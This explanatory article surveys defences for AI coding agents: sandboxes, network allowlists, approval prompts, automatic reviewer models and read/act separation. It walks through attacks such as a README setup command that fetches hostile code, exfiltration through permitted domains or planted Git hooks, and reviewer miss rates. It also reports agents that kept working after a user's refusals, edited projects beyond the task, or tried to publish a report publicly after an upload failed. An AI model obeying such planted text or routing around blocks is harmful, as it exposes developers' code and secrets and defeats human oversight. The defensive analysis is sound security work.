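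Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes an attack on agents such as Claude Code that researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated in June 2026. It starts with an unfamiliar project that the developer wants to try. The README's normal-looking setup steps include a Python package that fails on first use with a message to run an initialization command. The agent treats this as a routine error and runs the command, which fetches text from a place the attacker controls and executes it. The attacker then has a live session on the developer's computer, with the developer's privileges and access to any keys stored there.

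The hostile code was never in the repository, so neither a human reviewer nor a scanner would have found it there. A careful reader might have questioned a setup script that runs whatever it downloads, but many legitimate installers do the same.

Training a model to distrust instructions in files helps less against this attack than against most of the earlier ones, because setting up a project means following its README. A developer working by hand might have been fooled too. The agent only made the attack easier by working through the error without checking its cause.

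0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute, including anything it fetches. This would help, although an attacker could change the fetched text after the check but before the command runs. The researchers also advise developers to treat setup scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever their AI tool recommends. Help Net Security gives no success rate or model version, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

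If the operating system had refused the connection, the script would have had nothing to execute, whatever the model made of the README.

### How a sandbox enforces its limits

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what the model's commands can do. When the model requests a command, the harness asks the operating system to start it with reduced permissions. The operating system then refuses any attempt to open a file or connection outside the limits. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the limits also apply to every program the command starts. In 0DIN's demonstration, a sandboxed setup command would have passed its limits on to the script it called.

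An operating-system sandbox checks the file or network address that a program actually requests, so it doesn't have to interpret the command. Claude Code's GitHub step was instead checking the text of commands when Meged got past its checks.

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access and a reliable way to identify the source of each request. A sandbox checks every access made by the commands it covers. It doesn't need to identify the source, because it applies the same limits whether the developer's request or a stranger's text prompted the command. As a result, it also blocks harmless requests that fall outside those limits.

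*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) favors sandboxes because they don't depend on a model's judgment. Willison writes that the AI checks Anthropic and OpenAI have built into their agents appear to work well, but they are specific to those products and can misjudge an action. Sandboxes' independence from the model matters most to people who use cheaper or local models, which he considers more prone to mistakes and easier to attack.

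Coding agents are harder to sandbox on some operating systems than others. macOS includes a suitable mechanism, Seatbelt, and Linux has bubblewrap. Windows had nothing suitable, so Codex users there had to either approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. Wiesen, who works on Codex at OpenAI, rejected AppContainer, Windows's isolation system for apps, because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may use any tool the developer has installed. He also rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, because Codex has to work with the developer's real files and tools.

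OpenAI's first Windows prototype restricted file writes effectively but network access only weakly. It changed the settings that many programs use to connect to the internet, so that Git and package installers would fail. A program that ignored those settings could still connect, so Wiesen calls the protection "advisory".

A firewall could enforce the network limit only if its rules could distinguish the agent's commands from other programs. The commands ran under the developer's own account, so a rule blocking that account would also have cut off the developer's browser. A rule blocking Python would have affected every Python program on the machine. OpenAI therefore created separate local Windows accounts for the commands, and the firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. Setting up these accounts requires administrator rights, which the first design had tried to avoid.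 GitLab's service accounts have a similar purpose.

### What Codex allows by default

OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode and asks the developer when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Each default is a compromise, and OpenAI acknowledges that some leave gaps.

Commands can change files only in the project and in temporary folders, so a mistaken or hostile command can't delete another project. The agent's job is to edit the project, and Wiesen notes that tighter limits would make it ask for approval constantly.

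Inside the project, Codex's sandbox makes Git's data and two folders for agent settings read-only. Codex's settings can include the sandbox's limits, so a command that changed them might loosen those limits for the next session. The attack on Copilot's editor settings used this kind of weakness. Git's folder can contain hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit. If a sandboxed command planted a hook there, the hook would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer committed something.

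Other files in the project can cause the same problem. Bolin (2026) acknowledges in *Inside the Codex sandbox* that a command could alter a package that the developer's editor later runs. The editor is outside the sandbox and has the developer's full access. Cline's shared cache created a similar weakness in its release pipeline. OpenAI can't simply make packages read-only as well, since installing and updating them is ordinary work. The protected folders Wiesen lists also wouldn't normally contain AGENTS.md, which usually sits in the project's main folder. Meged's attack on OpenAI's workflow relied on an agent writing that file.

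Commands have no internet access unless the developer allows it. Wiesen explains that malicious code could otherwise send data from the machine to an outsider. This limit would also have stopped 0DIN's script from fetching its hostile text. But it doesn't cover MCP tools, so a tool that posts GitHub comments could still publish something a command had read.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company-wide policy for its own staff that lets the agent's web tool fetch pages only from OpenAI's cache. This is presumably because the owner of a website can see the address in a live request, and that address can contain private data.

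Commands in the sandbox can read files almost anywhere on the disk. Developer tools depend on libraries, language runtimes and personal settings in many places, so a narrow limit would break many of them. On Windows, OpenAI's sandbox runs commands under separate user accounts, which Windows would normally stop from reading the developer's profile folder. OpenAI's setup program gives these accounts read access to that folder so that ordinary tasks work.

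Bolin acknowledges that this leaves keys elsewhere on the disk readable. This also weakens the protection a narrow token offers. In the worked example, a developer could read 12 private repositories and might have copies of all of them on one laptop. An agent working on the public library with a token for only that library could not fetch the private repositories from GitHub, but it could read the copies on the disk.

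With the network off, a command can't send those files anywhere, but it can write them into the public library's folder. If the developer then commits and pushes the agent's work without reading it closely, the private code becomes public through the developer's own account.

Developers can tighten the limits on what an assistant can read. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature in which named profiles combine rules for files and network destinations. A profile can limit commands to the project and the few system files that common tools need, and can deny access to particular files or to files whose names match a pattern. Administrators can restrict which profiles employees may choose. Allowing a short list of folders takes more effort to get working than denying a long list of files, but it is safer because a deny list protects only the secrets its author thought of.

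### How other products compare

The main coding assistants now offer some kind of sandbox or firewall, but they differ in what it covers and whether it is on. In late 2026 the defaults were:

| Product | On by default? | What the limits cover | Network access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, on the developer's machine | Yes | Commands the agent runs | None |
| Claude Code, on the developer's machine | No | Shell commands | No approved domains; the permission mode decides what happens to others |
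| GitHub Copilot app, local sessions | No | The agent's shell | Set for each project |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Yes, unless an administrator turns it off | Processes started through the agent's shell tool | GitHub, plus a list of package sources |

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that developers have to turn on. Its defaults resemble those of Codex. Commands can write to the project and read most of the machine, including the files that usually hold server keys and Amazon credentials. They also inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. Developers can block access to these credentials with separate settings. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows, so commands run without it there.

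Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, or MCP servers. The sandbox's list of approved domains therefore doesn't limit the web tool. Blocking a key file in the sandbox settings doesn't block it for the built-in Read tool either, because that tool follows separate permission rules. A developer who sets only the sandbox settings or only the permission rules may think a secret is protected when the model can still open it.

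Anthropic wrote in an early post, *Beyond permission prompts*, that with sandboxing even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". In later documentation, it warns that any agent with network access can leak data it can read, and that any agent with write access to the project can change the code. The later description is more accurate, given how much the default sandbox lets commands read.

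GitHub released Copilot's local sandbox as a public preview on 23 September 2026. Users can set folder access, network access and Git credentials for each project, and employers can impose stricter rules (GitHub, 2026). The Copilot app and command-line program have separate settings, so developers have to set up the sandbox in each.

GitHub's cloud agent runs on GitHub's machines instead of a laptop, and a firewall limits its internet access. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so reviewers can see that something odd may have happened. The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or the steps that prepare the machine, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it. Since April 2026, organizations have been able to configure the firewall for all their repositories at once. GitHub's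 *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* explains that otherwise each repository has its own settings.

In Willison's prototypes, released in November 2026, the agent runs on the developer's Mac, but its commands run in a separate Linux system that contains only the folders the developer chooses to share. The commands therefore cannot read private repositories in other folders. The Linux system has no network access by default, and a credential proxy outside it can hold the API keys.

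Willison kept the agent outside the sandbox so that it couldn't change itself or its immediate surroundings, and so that the boundary would be easier to audit. The agent's commands can't use programs installed on the Mac, so this set-up wouldn't suit a project that needs Apple's development tools. The same approach works with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

### When the sandbox cannot start

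A sandbox depends on operating system features that some machines lack or have turned off. Without those features, the software can either fail open, which means it runs the agent without protection, or fail closed, which means it doesn't run the agent. Copilot's local sandbox fails closed and shows an error message.

GitLab's Duo Agent Platform normally runs its flows in a sandbox, but if the sandbox is unavailable, by default it runs them without the network rules. The sandbox is built on Anthropic's open-source sandbox software, which Claude Code also uses. According to GitLab, the sandbox requires a machine image that includes this software, a GitLab runner (a machine that carries out automated jobs), and permission for the job to create the isolated environment. If any of these is missing, the job's log records a warning.

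The flow still completes its task, so nobody has a reason to open the log. A team that builds its own image and leaves out the sandbox software would run every flow without the protection. Those flows could reach any domain the runner can reach, regardless of the team's list of approved domains.

Failing open lets customers keep using their flows when their runners can't support the sandbox. Since version 19.6, an administrator can choose a setting that makes these flows fail instead. The setting applies to every project in the group, and a project can't override it in its own configuration file. GitLab acknowledges that the check behind this setting can't guarantee isolation for a project with its own image or setup script. The check only looks for the sandbox program in the job, and such a project decides where that program comes from.

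In a fuller Japanese version of the same article, GitLab describes a flow called Sandbox Probe that teams can use to test their rules. The agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output without interpreting it. The scripts make 14 checks, such as trying to write to a protected folder and reach five domains. The report's opening lines show whether the sandbox was active. All 14 results matched expectations in both of GitLab's network modes on 16 October 2026, and again in one of them on 17 November.

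Those results are for GitLab's default image, and a customer with a different one would have to run the probe again. The probe did not test the rule that blocks reading the folder of server keys, because the default image has no such folder. It also did not test traffic to private networks, which bypasses the proxy.

A project's setup script is another exception. It runs before the sandbox starts and can read everything in the flow's environment, including a token belonging to the user who started the flow. Anyone who can change the script can therefore affect what runs with a colleague's credentials. GitLab reads the script's configuration file only from the project's default branch, so a stranger's merge request can't change the script until somebody accepts the request. The automated reviewers in GitInject lacked this protection for CLAUDE.md. GitLab also recommends that a security reviewer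 approve every change to the configuration file.

Software can also fail open because of a bug. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one in the shared sandbox software, which didn't properly enforce the network limit if the user had approved no domains. Someone who chose the strictest setting could therefore have had an open network. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. A test like GitLab's would have caught the bug, which was not visible in the settings.

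### Why an allowlist can leak data

An agent with no network access can't install packages or read online documentation, so most teams allow some destinations, usually with an allowlist that names the permitted domains and blocks all others. An allowlist would probably have stopped 0DIN's attack, since few teams would have approved the attacker's server.

A permitted domain can be an exfiltration channel if it accepts uploads from the public. The company's private repositories and a stranger's public one are both on github.com. A May 2026 version of Claude Code's documentation states that the tool's proxy checks only the name of the requested host and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. A rule that permits github.com therefore can't distinguish a push to the company's repository from one to the stranger's. Anthropic warned in October 2025 that allowing broad domains such as github.com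 could let data out. It suggests a custom proxy for users who need encrypted traffic inspected.

Attackers can also use package registries to take data out of a sandbox. Developers need the registries for downloads, but many let anyone with an account publish, including an attacker. GitHub's default list of allowed sites for its cloud agent includes the registries of about eleven popular programming languages, along with container registries such as Docker Hub, where people share ready-made software environments. GitLab warns that its own recommended list opens access to package registries, code hosts and broad cloud domains, any of which could be used to leak data. It advises teams to turn the list on only when they need it.

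A permitted service can leak data even if it doesn't accept uploads, as Meged showed with Hugging Face's download counters. It may also forward requests elsewhere, as GitHub's image proxy and Bing's image search did. GitLab points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service can also use that service's connections.

Teams can reduce this risk in several ways:

- GitHub's firewall accepts rules for a particular web address as well as a whole domain, so an administrator can permit one project's folder on a server and block the rest.
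- A company can run its own package registry, add it to the list and turn off the recommended public ones. The agent can then install approved packages without a direct connection to a public registry.
- GitLab lets the owner of a group ignore domains that individual projects add, and a denied domain stays blocked even if another list permits it.

Network limits don't work well against leaks through the platform that hosts the code. GitHub's firewall always permits the hosts that Copilot uses to communicate with GitHub, and Guan used that path to send out stolen credentials in an ordinary push. OpenAI's internal policy for Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Under that policy, a connection to an attacker's server would be blocked or need approval, but a code host would normally be an expected destination. What the agent can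 publish there depends mainly on its token's permissions.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

An approved network destination can also change after approval. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine, which isolates it much more strongly than limits on single commands do. A credential proxy on the developer's computer keeps the API keys away from the agent.

Developers can install third-party "kits" that configure an agent. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive a key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the software didn't check the destinations again on later runs. A malicious update to the kit could therefore redirect requests to an attacker's server, and the proxy would add the real key without asking the developer. Endor Labs, the security company that found the flaw,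 confirms in *CVE-2026-136998* that the attack needed only one earlier approval.

The virtual machine worked as intended, but the proxy outside it sent the key to the wrong place. The attacker did not have to escape the virtual machine or manipulate the model, but had to control a kit that the developer had already approved. Far fewer people could therefore have exploited this flaw than could post a hostile issue.

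PCQuest lists 13 affected services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub. The researcher, Peyton Kennedy, demonstrated the flaw with a test Anthropic key, but a stolen GitHub token could expose private source code if the token had permission to read it. The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November 2026. Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations. PCQuest reports no confirmed widespread exploitation.

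However, the security logs didn't record that the proxy had added a key to a request, so a theft would have looked like normal traffic. Developers who used third-party kits with an affected version can't use those logs to rule out a theft. The update prevents further leaks through this flaw, but a leaked key keeps working until the developer replaces it.

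## Approval prompts and automatic reviewers

When a sandbox blocks something the task needs, such as a download from a server that isn't on the allowlist, Codex asks the developer for approval. Other assistants have asked far more often. As late as March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

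### What the developer has to judge

A permission prompt typically shows the command the agent is trying to run, or the file or tool it is trying to use. The developer can refuse the request or approve it once. Many products also offer to approve the same kind of action for the rest of the session, or permanently. These broader approvals also cover requests the agent hasn't made yet, so the developer can't see everything they are approving. The Docker Sandboxes flaw depended on a lasting approval.

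If the assistant reviewing the stranger's pull request asks for approval before each step, it first asks to read a file in a private repository. The developer can't tell from its name whether the review needs the file. The assistant then asks to post the finished review, which contains the stolen passage. To answer correctly, the developer would have to read the whole review, recognize the passage as private and remember that the pull request is public.

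Commands are even harder to review because the developer needs to know what a command will do, including anything it downloads, and whether the result can be undone. The setup command in 0DIN's attack looked harmless on its own.

The prompt also can't show whose text led the model to make the request, because a tool request doesn't record it.

### How closely developers look

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, which is how private code would normally leave.

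Developers who reviewed the agent's code closely were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.41 to 1.42), but the survey is too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

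Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a code reviewer can examine a finished change and return to it later, while someone answering a prompt has to predict, in the middle of another task, the effect of an action that hasn't happened and may never show up in the code. Only 20% of the respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and see more prompts, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers think experienced users may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of judging each request.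 That works when an agent misunderstands a bug report, but not for theft, because interrupting the agent can't bring back a file it has already posted.

The researchers advertised the survey mainly on LinkedIn, then added developers outside North America through Prolific, a service that supplies paid survey participants. Each valid response could earn $6. Of 583 submissions, the researchers kept 203. The largest cut removed 251 people recruited through LinkedIn who had finished in under 13 minutes. One response they later discarded contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". The screening may have removed some honest people who read quickly and kept some bots, but the main results were in the same direction in both channels.

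The survey relies on developers' own estimates of their habits. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can also be reasonable. The survey didn't cover allowlists, which approve many requests without a prompt.

### What people refuse

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at how people decide. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026. Half worked in Sweden, and most worked at large companies. They turned the recurring answers into a survey that 115 people completed, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Participants were unpaid and came through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

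Just under half of the 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. People paid more attention when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges (77%) or when they hadn't expected it (64%). They approved an action more readily when it fitted the task.

These rules are sensible for preventing damage but less suited to preventing theft. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but stealing source code starts with reading it. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. However, they might not recognize such a request, since the prompt may show only a file name.

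A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. They also point out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it edited other projects as well.

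Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, meaning that the agent does the work correctly. 59% asked for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy, without supervising every action. This is close to asking for least privilege, set once in advance. In the other survey, 56% wanted finer control over permissions or resources and 58% wanted lasting logs.

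### Fatigue in a long session

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful person would also approve most prompts, because most requests are harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which makes the 97% look worse. They evidently object when shown something they want to judge, though a plan is also easier to have an opinion about than a shell command.

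Anthropic tested more directly whether people pay attention to approval prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

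The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so a developer with private code on the machine might do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop from 17% to 5%. A third of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey also said they had become less careful over time.

For that reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past approvals. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or late for a deadline, so the clicks don't show that they want future requests approved automatically.

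Many people turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had approved every command that starts with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule lets the assistant do almost anything without a prompt.

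### Saved approvals that contain passwords

Saved approvals can also leak secrets. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the program stores the command word for word, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project folder.

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the copies exposed 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, about 2% of the repositories that contained the file. The secrets included a production database password and a database vendor's admin-level cloud key. Most of the repositories belonged to individuals, but Apiiro counted 63 organizations among the owners.

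Claude Code tries to keep the file out of Git by adding it to an ignore list in the developer's own settings. That list isn't copied with the project, so it can't protect a copy on another computer, and it has no effect on a file that someone has already committed.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that his team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. He said that nobody should check this file into source control. Because the program ignores the file automatically when it creates it, he concluded that people had created and committed the exposed files by hand. Apiiro's data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets, Claude was a co-author of the commit that changed the file. (Cybernews doesn't explain how the 1,105 relates to the 1,994.)

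Cherny also recommended secret scanning, but Apiiro found that two popular scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly miss passwords inside ordinary commands. The scanners look for recognizable key formats, and a password can be any word.

A broader rule, such as one approving every command that starts with a given program's name, would keep the password out of the file but also approve many commands the developer had never seen. A safer option is to keep the password in a secrets manager and have the command refer to it there. Anyone whose password has already leaked needs to replace it, because deleting the file doesn't remove the password from the project's history or from other people's copies.

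### A second model as the reviewer

Cherny also recommended auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026. A second model reviews the agent's requests, so the developer doesn't have to answer prompts or maintain a list of approvals. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

File reads and searches skip the reviewer because they change nothing, and edits inside the project skip it because the developer can inspect them later in version control. The user's narrow saved rules still apply, but auto mode ignores broad ones, such as blanket approval for Python. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to most outside tools. It first gives a quick yes or no, biased toward blocking. If the first pass blocks the action, the model evaluates the same request again with written reasoning.

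The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. The harness removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the verdict. It also removes tool results, which can contain text written by strangers. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like prompt injection. Because the reviewer can't see tool results, it may not be able to tell whether an agent trying to cancel a job found the job's name in a search or made it up.

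By default the reviewer blocks more than twenty kinds of action, including sending internal data outside, mass deletion and turning off logging. By August, Anthropic had instructed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outsider, even at the user's request. Before a push or a pull request, the software also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A network allowlist can't make that distinction between two repositories on the same site. In one incident inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude when it tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

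When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the person again. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

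OpenAI's reviewer, unlike Anthropic's, sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it can also run read-only checks. It therefore has more evidence about what an action would do, but some of that evidence may come from an outsider. When Anthropic tried giving its own reviewer the same extra material, the reviewer did worse in a test on real mistakes by agents. Whether OpenAI's reviewer would improve without that material is unknown.

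After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. This is roughly the distinction Salerno and colleagues asked for, but it still depends on the model following the instruction. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Both companies have published the share of dangerous actions that their reviewers let through:

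| Reviewer | What it had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
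| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its task | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | The hard set of MonitoringBench, judged by whole sessions | 3.9% |

The two companies used different tests, so the rows don't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate "the honest number" because those cases came from real work. That rate is based on nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

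Automatic reviewers rarely block actions they should allow. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and Auto-review passed 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's users had approved. Strict reviewers are easy to build, but developers would switch them off. Anthropic's quick first pass alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about twenty times as many as the full process.

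The main argument for an automatic reviewer is that its block rate doesn't fall as a session goes on, and in the testers' study it stayed the same however long the session lasted. The reviewer also stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six commands that it had allowed. Having a tired person check what the reviewer allowed would therefore have added very little. For developers who have already turned their prompts off, even a reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement.

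Tests of prompt injection don't clearly show how much automatic reviewers help. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without any reviewer, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The difference was larger in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Some of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

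An automatic reviewer is also a model and can be wrong about cases its makers didn't test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. This result is weak evidence about everyday use, but it shows how much a miss rate depends on who writes the test. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Auto-review could be misled, and they don't expect any system of this type to offer firm guarantees. Both companies present their reviewers as an addition to other protections, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems.

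Auto mode doesn't review file reads, and Auto-review doesn't review anything the sandbox already permits, which by default includes reading most of the disk. An agent could therefore open a private repository on the developer's laptop without approval from a person or a reviewer, and the reviewer could prevent a theft only when the agent tried to send the code somewhere.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

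## Separating reading from acting

Auto mode and Auto-review both act only when a model that may already have read hostile text requests a risky action. Another approach is to design the system so that a component that has read untrusted input cannot itself make consequential changes or send private data out.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a stricter requirement in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. They count the agent's answers as actions, because an answer can leak data or steer the next agent that reads it. They don't expect better training or attack detection to achieve this for an agent that can do any task, so they ask which narrower agents could still do useful work.

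In GitHub's products, a person or ordinary software acts on what the reading component found. In several research designs, another model does this without ever seeing the untrusted text.

### Branch limits and human review in GitHub's cloud agent

In GitHub's cloud agent, the same model reads the task and writes the code, but GitHub limits where the agent can put its work and leaves the most consequential steps to people.

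According to GitHub, only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and comments from anyone else never reach it. The agent can push to only one branch, normally a new one that GitHub creates for the task. If somebody mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it works on that request's branch instead. Any pull request the agent opens is a draft, which it can't mark as ready, approve or merge.

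The developer who asked for the work can't approve the pull request either. Many projects require a second person to approve every change. Without this rule, a developer could get around that requirement by having the agent write a change and then approving it.

Pipeline jobs don't start on the agent's pull request until someone with write access approves them. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could write a test that reads the job's credentials, and the pipeline might run it before anyone had looked at the code. Repository administrators can turn this protection off, so GitHub advises companies to tell administrators in advance which setting to use. GitHub also recommends requiring specific teams to approve changes to the files that configure Copilot and its MCP servers.

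According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can change only the repository its task belongs to. By default it can also read only that repository, although MCP tools can give it wider access. In the worked example with 40 private repositories, an agent with default settings and a task in the public library could not reach any of them. Microsoft also warns that the agent ignores content exclusions, the setting companies use to keep Copilot away from particular files. The page is out of date on at least one point, since the agent now signs its commits, so it may be out of date on content exclusions too.

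GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, before passing an issue or comment to the agent. Guan's attack on Copilot used a hidden comment, so either the filter missed it or GitHub has since improved the filter. The filter doesn't remove visible instructions, and a maintainer who assigns a stranger's long bug report to the agent may not have read every line.

Automations start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. By default they ignore events from people without write access. If the owner changes that, strangers' text can become part of the prompt, so GitHub lets the owner choose which tools each automation has. For example, an automation that only labels issues doesn't need a tool for pushing code. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the automation's creator, who can't approve them.

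These limits protect a project's code better than its secrets. In a public repository, anyone can read the agent's branch as soon as the agent pushes it, before a reviewer has seen it. In Guan's attack, the credentials leaked through an ordinary push. In a private repository, the branch is as private as the rest of the code, so an attacker would need another way to get the secrets out.

### Proposing a write and applying it

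GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from acting more sharply. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent job has read-only permissions, so the agent can't write to GitHub. When the agent tries to post a comment or open a pull request, its tool only records the request.

Once the agent has finished, ordinary software filters these requests. GitHub lets the team choose which kinds of write to permit and how many of each, and the software also removes unwanted content such as web addresses and recognizable secrets. In a separate job, a model that also can't write to GitHub then checks for leaked credentials, malicious code and policy breaches. If it finds a threat, the run ends without changing the project. Otherwise, further jobs apply the requests, each with only the permissions it needs for its kind of write.

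By default, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows one comment and one new pull request per run, if the team has permitted those actions. A hijacked agent therefore can't flood a project with comments. It also has no write-access token that an attacker could steal, unlike the agent in Daelman's attack on Google's workflow.

The checking model has the same weakness as OpenAI's automatic reviewer, because it reads text that a hijacked agent may have written. Without write access, it can at worst approve a request it should have stopped.

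With this design, a write such as a comment can take effect before anyone has read it. GitHub also offers an experimental output that merges pull requests once policy checks pass, and another that approves a waiting pipeline run. If a team permits both, the workflow can make two decisions that GitHub's cloud agent leaves to people.

GitHub also limits what the agent can read. A filter ranks each item by who wrote it and whether the project has accepted it. Merged changes rank highest, followed by content from members and collaborators, which counts as "approved", then content from other contributors, and finally content from everyone else. By default, the filter admits only content ranked "approved" or higher in public repositories. A team can also set up a label that maintainers use to let an outsider's issue through.

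The default minimum doesn't suit workflows meant to read reports from strangers. GitHub suggests a lower minimum for sorting issues filed by the public. For spam detection, it suggests no minimum, as long as the workflow's outputs are reviewed before they take effect.

### The permitted comment in GitLost

GitLost is a good test of this design because the private README leaked through a comment, a kind of write the workflow's configuration allowed, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

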